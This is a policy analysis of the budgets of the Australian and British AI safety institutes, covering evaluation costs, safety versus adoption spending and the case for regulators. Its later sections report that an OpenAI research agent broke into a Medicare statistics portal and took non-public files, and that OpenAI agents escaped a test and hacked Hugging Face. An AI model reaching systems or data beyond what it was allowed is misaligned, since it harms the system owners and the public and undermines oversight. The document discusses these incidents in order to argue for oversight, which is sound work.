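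The mid-year update also redirects A$147.6 million over five years from other programmes in the industry portfolio to the government's other priorities there. The paper doesn't connect these savings with the institute. The institute's A$29.8 million is new funding for it, but the money may already have been in the portfolio, and part of it may have come from a grants programme for industry.

Britain's 2025 spending review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of £2 billion for the country's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so adding the two amounts would count the institute's money twice.

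### Britain's £240 million, and another £120 million

The £240 million covers four years, from 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year. DSIT's research and development plans also list £66 million for 2025/26, but the total excludes it. Dividing the total by all five years gives £48 million a year, which is a fifth too low. The AI Security Institute advertises £66 million per financial year, which was right for 2025/26, but the planned budget is 9% lower in each of the following four years.

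In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, which more than reverses this cut. The sentence announcing the money doesn't specify a period, although the same release describes funding for studying AI's effect on jobs as "£10 million per year".

The institute's yearly budget depends heavily on the period the £120 million covers, which has not been stated. Spread over 2026/27 to 2029/30, the money would raise the budget from £60 million to £90 million a year. Spread over 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise it to £100 million. If the institute has to spend it all in one year, the budget would reach £180 million and then drop sharply. The first two cases seem likelier than the last, but until the Treasury publishes a yearly breakdown, it is safer to write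 "£60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period". Even a published breakdown may change, since HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules the next spending review for 2027.

The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are useful, but they don't belong in a total of public money because they can't pay salaries and the companies set the prices that determine what they are worth.

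The institute's £66 million budget pays for policy and operations staff, computing and research grants as well as its 100 or so technical staff, so the budget per technical employee, about £660,000, is not a measure of their pay. The institute doesn't say how many years its £15 million or more in grants covers.

The UK institute's budget does not include its priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. An institute without such access has to rent computing out of its own funds. Weatherall cites an assessment by the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian research body, which found that Australia needs more computing power for research and public-interest work. Comparing only the two budgets therefore makes Australia's institute look better resourced, relative to the UK's, than it is.

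The £660,000 figure is useful only as a check on the table's figure of 30 for Australia's institute. If that institute spent its A$7.5 million in the same proportions as Britain's, it would have about six technical staff. It probably won't, because a small institute can choose not to fund a large grants programme, but the real number is still probably closer to six than to 30.

### Britain is the exception

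The next table gives the budgets of five institutes in Australian dollars. It uses £1 = A$1.92, the rate implied by Weatherall's conversion in July 2026, and £1 = US$1.34, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in late October. Because the rates come from different dates, the figures are adequate for a rough ranking but not for a budget bid.

| Institute | Published figure | Per year, in A$ | Basis |
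|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million over four years | 115 million | Department's plans, without the extra £120 million |
| United States | About US$10 million a year | 14 million | Press report |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | 11 million | Weatherall's article |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 10 million | Press report and Weatherall's article |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | 7.5 million | Budget paper |

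The Canadian row shows how easy it is to lose track of a currency. Dudley-Nicholson's report gives "$50 million" without specifying the country, and Weatherall's article gives A$50 million. Canadian and Australian dollars are worth roughly the same, so the confusion matters little here, but the same mistake with American dollars would be serious. The rows based on press reports or an article are also less reliable than the British and Australian ones, and a treasury official should replace them with figures from budget documents before relying on them.

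Japan, South Korea and India are missing because their institutes belong to larger bodies or programmes, whose budgets don't show how much the institutes themselves receive. Better measures for the Japanese and South Korean institutes would be how many people work there full time, who pays the staff on loan from elsewhere, and what contracts the institute has signed. India's institute works through partner institutions, so the grants matter more than a count of its own staff, which would miss most of the work.

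Australia is at the bottom of the table, but not far below Canada, Singapore or the United States. In 2026–27, its best-funded year, it gets about as much as Canada's yearly average. Britain gets eight times as much as the next institute on the list. This suggests that the question Australians usually ask, why their country spends so much less than Britain, applies to almost every other government in the network.

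Testing a given model for a given risk costs about the same in Australia as in the United States, so a country's size is a weak reason for giving its institute a small or large budget.

### What one evaluation takes

Suppose an institute wants to test whether a new model can carry out cyber-attacks without help. The team first adapts its existing tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and checks that they run properly with the new model. The model then attempts each task many times. Staff have to read a good share of the records because automatic scores can be wrong. The model may have passed by finding the answer in a file left there by accident, or failed only because a tool crashed. Finally, the team discusses the results with the developer and writes them up.

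These numbers are invented but plausible. Five people might need six weeks for this, and at A$250,000 per person a year, their time would cost about A$144,000. Running 100 tasks ten times each, at A$20 of computing per attempt, would add A$20,000. Paying outside specialists to check the hardest cases might add A$30,000, bringing the total to about A$194,000.

Computing can cost much more when the model works as an agent, because it may spend hours on a single task. If each attempt costs A$300, the same test uses A$300,000 of computing, twice the cost of the staff. Six such tests a year would cost nearly A$2 million for computing and specialists. Under the 70:30 split above, the Australian institute has A$2.2 million in an average year for everything except its own staff, so very little would be left for biological risks, travel or commissioned research.

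Cutting the number of attempts at a task saves money but can cause testers to miss a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds one time in ten, the chance that it fails all ten attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The testers would then wrongly report that it can't do the task. Even a rare success matters, because an attacker can keep trying. To bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%, testers need 29 attempts, which nearly triples the computing cost.

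Time is often a tighter limit than money. If a developer gives testers four weeks instead of six, the 30 person-weeks of work need seven or eight people at once. If two developers release models in the same month, the two tests need 15 people. An institute with 20 staff, some of whom are policy advisers or managers, could have the budget for both tests and still have to turn one down because it has too few testers.

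This assumes the tasks already exist. Writing and checking a new set can take much longer than running it, so the first evaluation of a risk is usually the most expensive. A small institute can save a lot here by using free tools such as Britain's Inspect.

### Relying on larger allies

One defence of a small budget is that Australia needn't pay to test a model Britain has already tested. Ayres said at the launch that the institute would work across the global network of institutes, and it has since signed agreements with the British and Canadian ones.

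Allies can share much of the work of testing frontier models, because a model that can write working attack code in London can also do it in Sydney. They can exchange results, tasks and the software that runs the tasks, so a second full test of the same model would often be a poor use of scarce staff. Australia would gain more by testing something Britain hasn't and trading the results.

But an ally decides what to test and when to share the results. It may have promised a developer to keep results on an unreleased model confidential, or its government may classify them. The American administration's reported instruction to stop publishing capability reports shows how quickly an ally's results can become unavailable. An ally's remit can also leave gaps. Australia can't borrow bias tests from the British institute, which has been told not to focus on bias.

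In April 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, wrote in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the British institute had been able to test Mythos, an Anthropic model she called a major threat to companies' cyber security. Australia had no such chance, and she doubted that its institute could have contributed much. Australian officials could learn from Britain's findings what the model can do, but not which Australian hospitals run the software it can break into.

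Work that depends on local law, languages or services can't come from abroad. No British test would show whether a chatbot applies Australian privacy law correctly, gives the right income limit for an Australian pension, or correctly interprets a question in Kriol, a creole spoken in northern Australia. The same goes for permissions inside government systems. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that an AI agent had accessed a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An ally may know that the model behind an agent tends to exceed its instructions, but only someone in Australia can check what the portal would let the agent reach.

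The institute needn't do all this local testing itself, but someone has to do it, and it needs funding. Relying on allies can reduce the number of testers a country needs, but Australia still needs a few people able to run such tests themselves, so that they can judge whether a British finding still holds for a newer version of the model or one with different safeguards. Ideally, they would repeat a small part of each test.

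### Is the Australian budget too small?

Dudley-Nicholson reported that David Pocock, an independent senator, asked at Senate estimates why the institute would get so little funding compared with those in Britain and Canada. Senators use these hearings to question ministers and officials about spending. Pocock also asked why the government had not announced the appointment of the institute's head, Kate Conroy. He thought the government was out of step with Australians' concerns about what AI could do to democracy, society and jobs.

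Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one of three parts of a national AI plan. It was still recruiting. He pointed out that it sat inside a department, as the British and Canadian institutes do, and said that such bodies would "get stronger and better over time".

Pocock's comparison with Britain is sound, but the difference from Canada is smaller once both budgets are annualised. Ayres's comparison with the British and Canadian institutes was about where they sit, not their budgets. The budget paper also counts against his prediction, since it shows the institute's funding growing for only one year and then falling.

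Chaney wants Australia to spend up to A$100 million a year on its institute. She argues that Britain's institute gets early access to models because of its funding, which she puts at 16 times Australia's. She also argues that a stronger Australian institute would bring credibility, better regulation and a share of the growing business of testing AI. The multiple of 16 is about right for average annual funding, but the figure is 35 for 2025–26 and 11 for 2026–27.

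Her link between money and access is weaker. The American centre has agreements with at least five developers on about US$10 million a year, although it has the advantage of being in the developers' home country. An institute's budget, like its remit, probably matters less to developers than its expertise, which the money helps to pay for. She also mentions estimates that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, but that figure covers AI as a whole, and nobody has shown how much of it depends on the institute.

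At A$250,000 per person, with 30% set aside as before, A$100 million would pay for 280 people. An institute with a few dozen staff could not recruit that many specialists quickly, so much of the money would go unspent or to consultants. But there is broad support for some increase. Weatherall reports that speakers at the Sydney forum in July strongly backed a significantly higher budget. She also notes that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or roughly the Australian institute's annual budget every two and a half hours. An institute doesn't have to match that spending, because testing a model costs far less than building one.

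The cheapest improvement would be to keep the institute's budget at A$10.5 million in 2027–28 and 2028–29 instead of letting it fall. This would cost an extra A$5.2 million over the two years. The government could also add money for particular jobs, such as computing for long agent tests or a team that helps departments test their own systems, and ask after a year what each has produced. If the institute keeps turning down models because it lacks the staff or computing to test them, that would be much better evidence for a larger budget than the size of the British institute's budget.

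## Comparing safety money with adoption money

Another way to judge an institute's budget is to compare it with what the same government spends on using AI. Australia's budget update of December 2025 provided A$29.8 million over four years for the institute and A$225.2 million over the same period to put AI into the public service. The institute therefore gets about 13 cents for each dollar that goes to the adoption programme, though this ratio means little without knowing what each sum pays for.

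### What the A$225.2 million pays for

Finance minister Katy Gallagher announced the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service in November 2025. The government divides the plan's funding into four lines, whose rounded amounts add up to A$225.1 million.

| Purpose | Period | A$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI platform and GovAI Chat | Three years | 166.4 | 74% |
| Central delivery team | Four years | 28.9 | 13% |
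| Skills and workforce planning | Four years | 22.1 | 10% |
| Governance and AI Review Committee | Four years | 7.7 | 3% |

GovAI is a shared platform where agencies can try out AI, build their own tools and use approved models without negotiating a contract with each supplier. It includes GovAI Chat, the staff assistant. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief for Senate hearings in May, describes the delivery team as a new division that opened in January to speed up the use of AI across government. The governance money goes to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), Australia's digital unit, partly for a committee that advises on high-risk uses.

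None of this money is for the AI Safety Institute, which the budget update lists separately. Ayres and Charlton's *National AI Plan* puts the institute's funding at A$29.9 million, but with either figure the institute gets 13 cents for every dollar of adoption money. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* mistakenly reported the four-year total of just under A$30 million as the amount for each of the four years, which would raise the ratio to 53 cents.

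### The money the government is holding back

In the budget update, the government released only A$28.5 million of the GovAI money, for "initial work and assurance" over two years. The other A$137.9 million, or 61% of the whole adoption package, is in the Contingency Reserve, which holds money the government expects to spend but has not yet given to a department. To get it, the programme needs a further business case and a mid-pilot report.

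*GovAI* (2026), a Senate brief from the Department of Finance in February, says the business case must show value for money, fit the government's priorities and set out clear, costed options for expansion. Officials planned to spend the A$137.9 million between November 2026 and June 2028, or about A$6.9 million a month, which is nearly as much as the institute gets in an average year. The next budget update, normally published shortly before Christmas, should show whether ministers have released the money.

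None of the conditions in the brief mentions safety, although the pilot report could cover it. The programme did plan a check before an earlier, smaller step, a trial of GovAI Chat for up to 20,000 staff. The Department of Finance said in May 2026 that this trial would go ahead only if the programme board, helped by an independent assessment, found the tool ready. The previous trial, for up to 5,000 staff, had begun in April.

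The government could apply the same idea to the A$137.9 million by withholding it until the department publishes its test results. This would cost very little, and a department waiting for that much money would have a strong reason to comply. The institute has no comparable way to put pressure on a department.

The reserve also makes the ratio unstable. If ministers rejected the business case, the adoption package would shrink to A$87.3 million and the ratio would rise to 34 cents, even though the institute's funding would not change.

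### The ratio in each year

| Financial year | Adoption package (A$m) | Institute (A$m) | Institute's money per adoption dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 23.4 | 3.6 | 15 cents |
| 2026–27 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 12 cents |
| 2027–28 | 99.4 | 7.8 | 8 cents |
| 2028–29 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 50 cents |
| Four years | 225.2 | 29.8 | 13 cents |

The most worrying year is 2027–28, when adoption spending peaks and the institute's budget falls by a quarter. If GovAI Chat spreads through the public service on schedule, officials will bring new problems to their technical advisers just as the institute has less money to help.

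Safety funding then jumps to 50 cents per dollar of adoption funding, but only because the GovAI money runs out in June 2028. From 2029–30, the published figures are A$7.9 million a year for the institute and A$0.4 million for the adoption plan, so Australia would spend about 20 times as much on safety as on adoption. That is not credible, because if public servants come to rely on GovAI Chat, the government will have to fund it again or charge agencies for it, and the cost will appear in a later budget or in the agencies' own accounts.

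### Adding the AI Accelerator

*AI Accelerator initiative and Digital ID development win big* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the May 2026 budget offered up to A$70 million for the AI Accelerator. Counting the full amount brings the adoption total to A$295.2 million. The institute's ratio then falls to 10 cents per dollar of adoption money, and the governance line falls from 3.4% of the total to 2.6%. The government had initially offered up to A$20 million in March. If the A$70 million is in addition to that, the ratio is 9 cents.

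The accelerator uses an existing grants scheme, the Cooperative Research Centres programme, to help businesses and researchers develop and sell AI. It doesn't put chatbots into government departments. The 10-cent figure is therefore useful for looking at how much Australia spends on promoting AI in general, but the 13-cent figure is better for AI inside government.

Even that figure leaves out a good deal of adoption spending. The May budget included a long list of AI trials, for agencies from Veterans' Affairs to the National Library, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Canberra embraces AI data crunch for medicines to tax*. Some of the AI money is part of larger projects. The Australian Government's *Budget Measures 2026–27* (2026) provides A$105.9 million over four years to modernise environmental data and digital systems, "including through the use of artificial intelligence". Adding the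 whole amount to the package and the accelerator would cut the ratio to 7 cents, but much of it may pay for ordinary databases. Leaving it out counts the AI part as zero. Because the budget paper doesn't separate the two, we can say only that 13 cents is probably too high.

### What the ratio can and cannot show

In one budget update, the same ministers gave the adoption plan seven and a half times as much money as the institute. They may have had good reasons, but they can't claim that the two were equally urgent.

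The governance line is worth A$1.9 million a year, which would pay for about eight people at the A$250,000 per person assumed earlier for the institute. The federal government has 104 entities that must each appoint a chief AI officer, so each of the eight would have 13 entities to look after. The real capacity is larger, because the DTA already had staff working on AI and the review committee draws its members from across the public service, where their own agencies probably pay them. It still looks like enough to examine a few risky projects closely, but far too little to inspect every chatbot.

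The ratio of safety money to adoption money can't show whether a government chatbot is safe. Parliament could double the institute's budget without anyone testing GovAI Chat any further. A department in a country with no institute could still test its chatbot thoroughly.

Much of the safety spending is also inside the adoption package. The A$28.5 million for the first phase of GovAI covers assurance as well as building. The plan's three themes (trust, people and tools) can't be used to separate the money, because the government did not allocate funding by theme, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), in the version for February's hearings. A total for "trust" would be hard to interpret anyway, because that theme includes internal communications as well as policy and the review committee.

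Training is even harder to classify, because it encourages people to use AI but can also teach them to check the answers. More than 19,000 public servants completed a course on AI fundamentals in the nine months to March 2026. Counting the whole skills line as governance would raise governance from 3% of the package to 13%. Critics will tend to quote the lower figure and ministers the higher, and both are defensible.

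The two kinds of spending also grow at different rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot licence costs A$300 a year. Licences would cost A$6 million a year for 20,000 staff and A$30 million for 100,000. The larger group would need more support and produce more complaints, but it wouldn't need five times as many test questions. A falling ratio of safety spending to adoption spending may therefore mean only that more people are using the same well-tested tool.

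For these reasons a government shouldn't set a target for the ratio. The easiest ways to meet one would be to delay a useful service or to count training as safety spending. A minister could also meet it by negotiating a discount on licences.

### Britain's many denominators

In Britain, the ratio of safety money to adoption money depends almost entirely on which adoption figure is used. The table leaves out the AI Security Institute's extra £120 million, which has no stated period.

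| Possible adoption figure | Amount | Institute's budget | Institute's money per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | £1.76 billion | £240 million | 14p |
| Digital priorities across departments | £1.2 billion | £240 million | 20p |
| Government Digital Function, 2026–27 only | £564 million | £60 million | 11p |
| Competition for AI in public services | £100 million | £240 million | £2.40 |

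The 14p is close to Australia's 13 cents only by coincidence, because the action plan is a programme for the whole economy. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT lists among the plan's results a supercomputer in Bristol, zones for building AI infrastructure, and a Sovereign AI Unit backed by up to £500 million. None of these is a public service. If all £500 million came out of the plan's £2 billion, excluding it would raise the ratio to 19p.

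The £1.2 billion, which Civil Service World reported from the 2025 spending review, is closer to spending on government's own technology, but it covers much more than AI and may not cover the same years as the institute's money. The third row has a clear period, 2026–27, for which Biometric Update's *UK boosts digital transformation spending with increased DSIT funding* reports £361.9 million for the Government Digital Function's day-to-day spending and £202.5 million for investment. This money also pays for services such as GOV.UK One Login, which lets people sign in to government websites, and the published figures don't show how much goes to GOV.UK Chat.

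Only the competition is plainly about AI in public services. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced it in August. The competition is one programme among many, so treating it as all of Britain's adoption spending is just as misleading as the 11p figure. It would make Britain appear to spend more than twice as much on safety as on adoption.

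The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* announced £1.6 billion over four years for AI through UKRI, the country's main public research funder. The table also excludes this money, most of which is for research and innovation. Some may be for safety, since responsible and trustworthy AI is one of UKRI's six priorities. The total includes work that UKRI will do for DSIT, so adding it to DSIT's plans could count some money twice.

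Changes over time are a little more informative than the totals. DSIT gave the Government Digital Function £236.5 million for day-to-day spending in 2025–26. The 2026–27 figure is 53% higher, while the institute's planned budget fell by 9%, not counting the extra money the Treasury later promised. But DSIT explains in its 2026–27 estimate that day-to-day costs rise as mature services leave development, so part of the increase reflects services reaching the public. Those services still need checking, probably more than before.

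For the United States or Canada, an analyst would need an official total for spending on AI inside federal departments. A figure for national AI investment would have the same fault as Britain's £2 billion. Safety and adoption spending are hard to separate in the United States too, because the American centre's work on USAi directly supports adoption.

### The share of a chatbot's own budget

It is more useful to ask how much of a chatbot's own budget goes on testing it, monitoring it and providing redress, which means putting things right for people it has misled:

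> Checking share = (testing + monitoring + redress) ÷ total cost of the chatbot over the same period

A hypothetical public-facing chatbot costs A$20 million over three years. Of that, the department spends A$1.8 million on testing, A$1.2 million on monitoring and A$0.5 million on redress. The checking share is 3.5 ÷ 20, or 17.5%. Unlike the national ratio, this share includes testing paid for from the delivery budget and excludes work on frontier models unrelated to the service.

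The definition needs rules, because departments will otherwise count different things. Testing should include the time that benefits or tax staff spend writing correct answers to compare with the chatbot's, and the cost of repeating tests when the supplier changes the model. Monitoring should include the people who read samples of real conversations. Redress should include the staff who handle complaints, trace the people affected and correct their records. Ordinary debugging and general AI courses shouldn't count, or a project could raise its share by renaming work it was already doing.

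The right share to spend on checking varies between chatbots. Suppose a good set of test questions costs A$400,000 to write and check. That is 20% of a A$2 million project but only 2% of a A$20 million one, so a small agency may need a much higher share to do the same job. Price changes can also distort the share. If cheaper models saved the invented chatbot A$3 million, its checking share would rise from 17.5% to about 21% with no extra checking. Departments should therefore publish the amounts as well as the share.

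Governments should also publish their spending figures for each year. A project can spend heavily on tests before launch and nothing on monitoring afterwards, and a three-year average would hide this. Yearly figures would also show whether the money for handling complaints stops when the development funding does, even though people are still using the chatbot.

Australia's published project data cannot yet provide this measure. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Major digital projects list* (2026) gives each project's total budget and its "digital budget", but the digital budget combines testing with design, development, deployment and upkeep. Separating out testing shouldn't be difficult, because agencies must already plan and carry out assurance for their digital investments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Assurance on Digital & ICT Investments Factsheet*, and should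 have some idea of what it costs.

GovAI comes closest to having a published assurance budget, with A$28.5 million for "initial work and assurance". Assurance in the first phase therefore can't account for more than 17% of the programme's A$166.4 million. The true share must be well below that, because the A$28.5 million also pays for building the tool and running the trial. The Department of Finance could give the actual figure in its business case for the remaining A$137.9 million, which has to include costed options anyway.

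## Deciding whether an advisory institute is enough

A bigger budget lets an institute test more models, but it doesn't oblige companies to provide models for testing or report what their agents have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it three months later. The Australian government has since decided to add a regulator alongside the institute. Britain's institute still has no legal powers, though pressure to grant them grew throughout 2026.

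### What a state can add to advice

Voluntary testing agreements place the fewest demands on companies, which decide what to share and can stop at any time. To get such agreements, an institute needs a record of keeping secrets and testers skilled enough to make the company's effort worthwhile. These agreements can achieve a lot. According to Parallel Parliament, a British minister said in October 2025 that the AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers. But Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, describes a 2024 report in which a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models before release, although pre-release testing was meant to be a focus of its work. The MPs wanted the government to name the developers that had refused.

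A duty to report incidents requires a company to tell the government about certain events within a set time. The institute then needs somebody on duty to receive the reports, analysts who can judge how serious they are, and a quick way to reach whoever is affected. The law has to specify when the time limit begins. If it begins when the company's lawyers are satisfied that an incident took place, the report may come very late. The duty also depends on the company's own monitoring, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

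A duty to allow independent evaluation removes the company's right to refuse a test. The institute can do the testing itself, or write the methods and approve outside firms to do the testing. Much depends on who chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors they selected. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's way of letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight.

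Control over publication also matters. In November, the MP Liam Byrne complained to Britain's Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's recent report (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions are reasonable, but someone outside the company should be able to read the full text. An institute with security-cleared staff is an obvious candidate.

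A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what results would make it add safeguards or stop. Many developers publish one voluntarily. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and keep to it, which makes the framework a stronger tool than a report after the event. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out this law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The institute's job is to compare companies' promises with test results and to help define what counts as too dangerous, because a company that sets its own threshold can set one it will never reach.

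Penalties give organisations a reason to comply with the other duties. They can include fines, orders to withdraw a model and, in extreme cases, prosecution. An institute whose findings may lead to a penalty has to keep evidence that would hold up in court, including the exact version of the model, its settings and a record of every attempt. Researchers don't always keep such detailed records. The institute's testers may also have to spend days as witnesses.

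In the United States, a coalition of advocacy groups wants the government to go straight to setting binding standards and requiring independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made the request in a September letter to Senate leaders, also signed by Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. The groups welcomed companies' recent promises of openness but argued that these go only as far as the companies allow.

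### Australia's route to a regulator

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and was also planning an expert advisory body. In November 2025 it announced the AI Safety Institute. The National AI Plan, published a week later, relied on existing laws instead of the guardrails.

In July 2026 the government also decided to set up an AI office to coordinate regulation, according to iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office*. Coordination can stop two regulators from giving a company contradictory orders, or from each assuming that the other is handling a complaint, but it doesn't give either of them new powers. When the Medicare breach became public in September, Australia had an institute to study AI and plans for an office to coordinate its regulation, but still no dedicated AI safety law.

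Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the regulator on 10 November 2026. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that companies would have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, and that the regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government was still drafting the legislation and expected to introduce it in 2027, so the duties don't bind anyone yet.

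The bill will have to settle whether the independent evaluators will come from the institute, private firms or both, and whether companies must send incident reports to the regulator, the institute or the government's cyber security agencies. The planned drop in the institute's funding is also awkwardly timed, because it takes effect in July 2027, when the regulator may be asking for help with its first cases.

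### The Medicare portal breach

On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), it got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

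OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff found the email the following afternoon, during a daily check of the mailbox, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute, the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

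| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Closer monitoring of agents by OpenAI |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A rule that agencies pass such reports on at once |

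The total is 92 days. The split between the first two stages is a little uncertain, because OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August. If it did, the company waited longer than 29 days to report it.

The government and OpenAI agree on most of the facts. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese had seen no evidence that the agent reached personal information, though investigations were continuing. OpenAI had said in its email that its own review found no such evidence either, and no deleted data or lasting access. The company offered to brief Services Australia and share its evidence.

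Albanese and OpenAI disagree about the delay in reporting the breach. On 24 September Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the time OpenAI took and its use of a general government mailbox. An OpenAI spokesperson told the BBC that the company had learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". That would explain why it didn't report the breach in June or July, but not why it waited until 10 September.

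Albanese's complaint about the mailbox is fair but incomplete. OpenAI sent the right kind of message to the right agency, since the address exists for the public to report security weaknesses. Still, a company whose own agent has broken into a government server could be expected to telephone someone. The government then added more than a week's delay. A daily check is reasonable for tips from strangers, but it isn't much use when the message is urgent and the people who need it work in other departments.

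The institute had no part in finding the breach or in the first nine days of the government's response. If it had known earlier, it could have helped Services Australia judge what the agent had done, asked OpenAI for the agent's records and warned other agencies, which mattered because the agent had already tried one other government body. The weakness in the portal also probably stayed open until September, and somebody with worse intentions could have used it before then.

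Albanese ordered an urgent review when he disclosed the breach. According to Business Standard, the review recommended making "egregious regulatory non-compliance" a crime and creating a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that neglect sensible precautions against their own models causing harm. Albanese said the government would accept all the recommendations. These go well beyond the delay in admitting the breach, since they also cover what a company did before the incident.

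### Britain's institute without powers

Britain already had a much stronger institute when its debate began. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, praised the government institute's technical ability but said it depended on companies' cooperation and was cut off from regulatory action. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it found harm.

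That month several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, continued to defend voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to ask him what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping all possible interventions under consideration.

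Parliament was also having trouble reaching the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. This may have been only a scheduling problem. But a regulator set up by statute usually has to report to Parliament, whereas an institute inside a department answers to its minister, so MPs have to ask to hear from it.

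In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. Early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little, he said, because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. He argued from this that expert institutions matter as much as laws, and praised the AI Security Institute as one of them. The comparison supports his critics at least as well, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while the institute's testers must be invited.

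Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked later that month whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes its path as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder. Whether it is fit for purpose depends on what ministers expect it to do. Few public bodies match it as a laboratory, but it has never had the means to stop a dangerous release.

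The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case for change on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" and wants its talent protected. It also identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including no legal power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety, and at present the company's view prevails.

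Eleven days later, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

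News reports made the letter sound slightly more definite than the passages Burnham read out. According to The Straits Times, the letter said that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript that Byrne published, those words are Burnham's own comment. The passage he had just quoted describes how far the trend will go as highly uncertain.

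The letter shows how quickly an advisory institute can get the government's attention. Burnham received it on a Sunday and read it to a parliamentary committee the next day. But his response also shows how little he could order, since a company can still decline all of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that he had asked AI companies to be transparent and had offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also called for an international agreement that would include rapid incident reporting and outside checks on developers, and suggested to MPs that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.

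The only bill that Burnham's office named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and toughen fines. It wouldn't make the institute a regulator or give it a right to test models. When MPs first examined the bill, it also didn't require anyone to share incident reports with the institute. Australia's nine lost days suggest that this omission is worth fixing. By early December the government had announced no bill to give the institute's testing a legal basis.

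### Should the testers also enforce?

A government that wants enforcement powers can give them to its institute or to a separate body. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the AI Security Institute to become the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a dedicated regulator, which would make it easier for the AI Security Institute to keep its current testing role.

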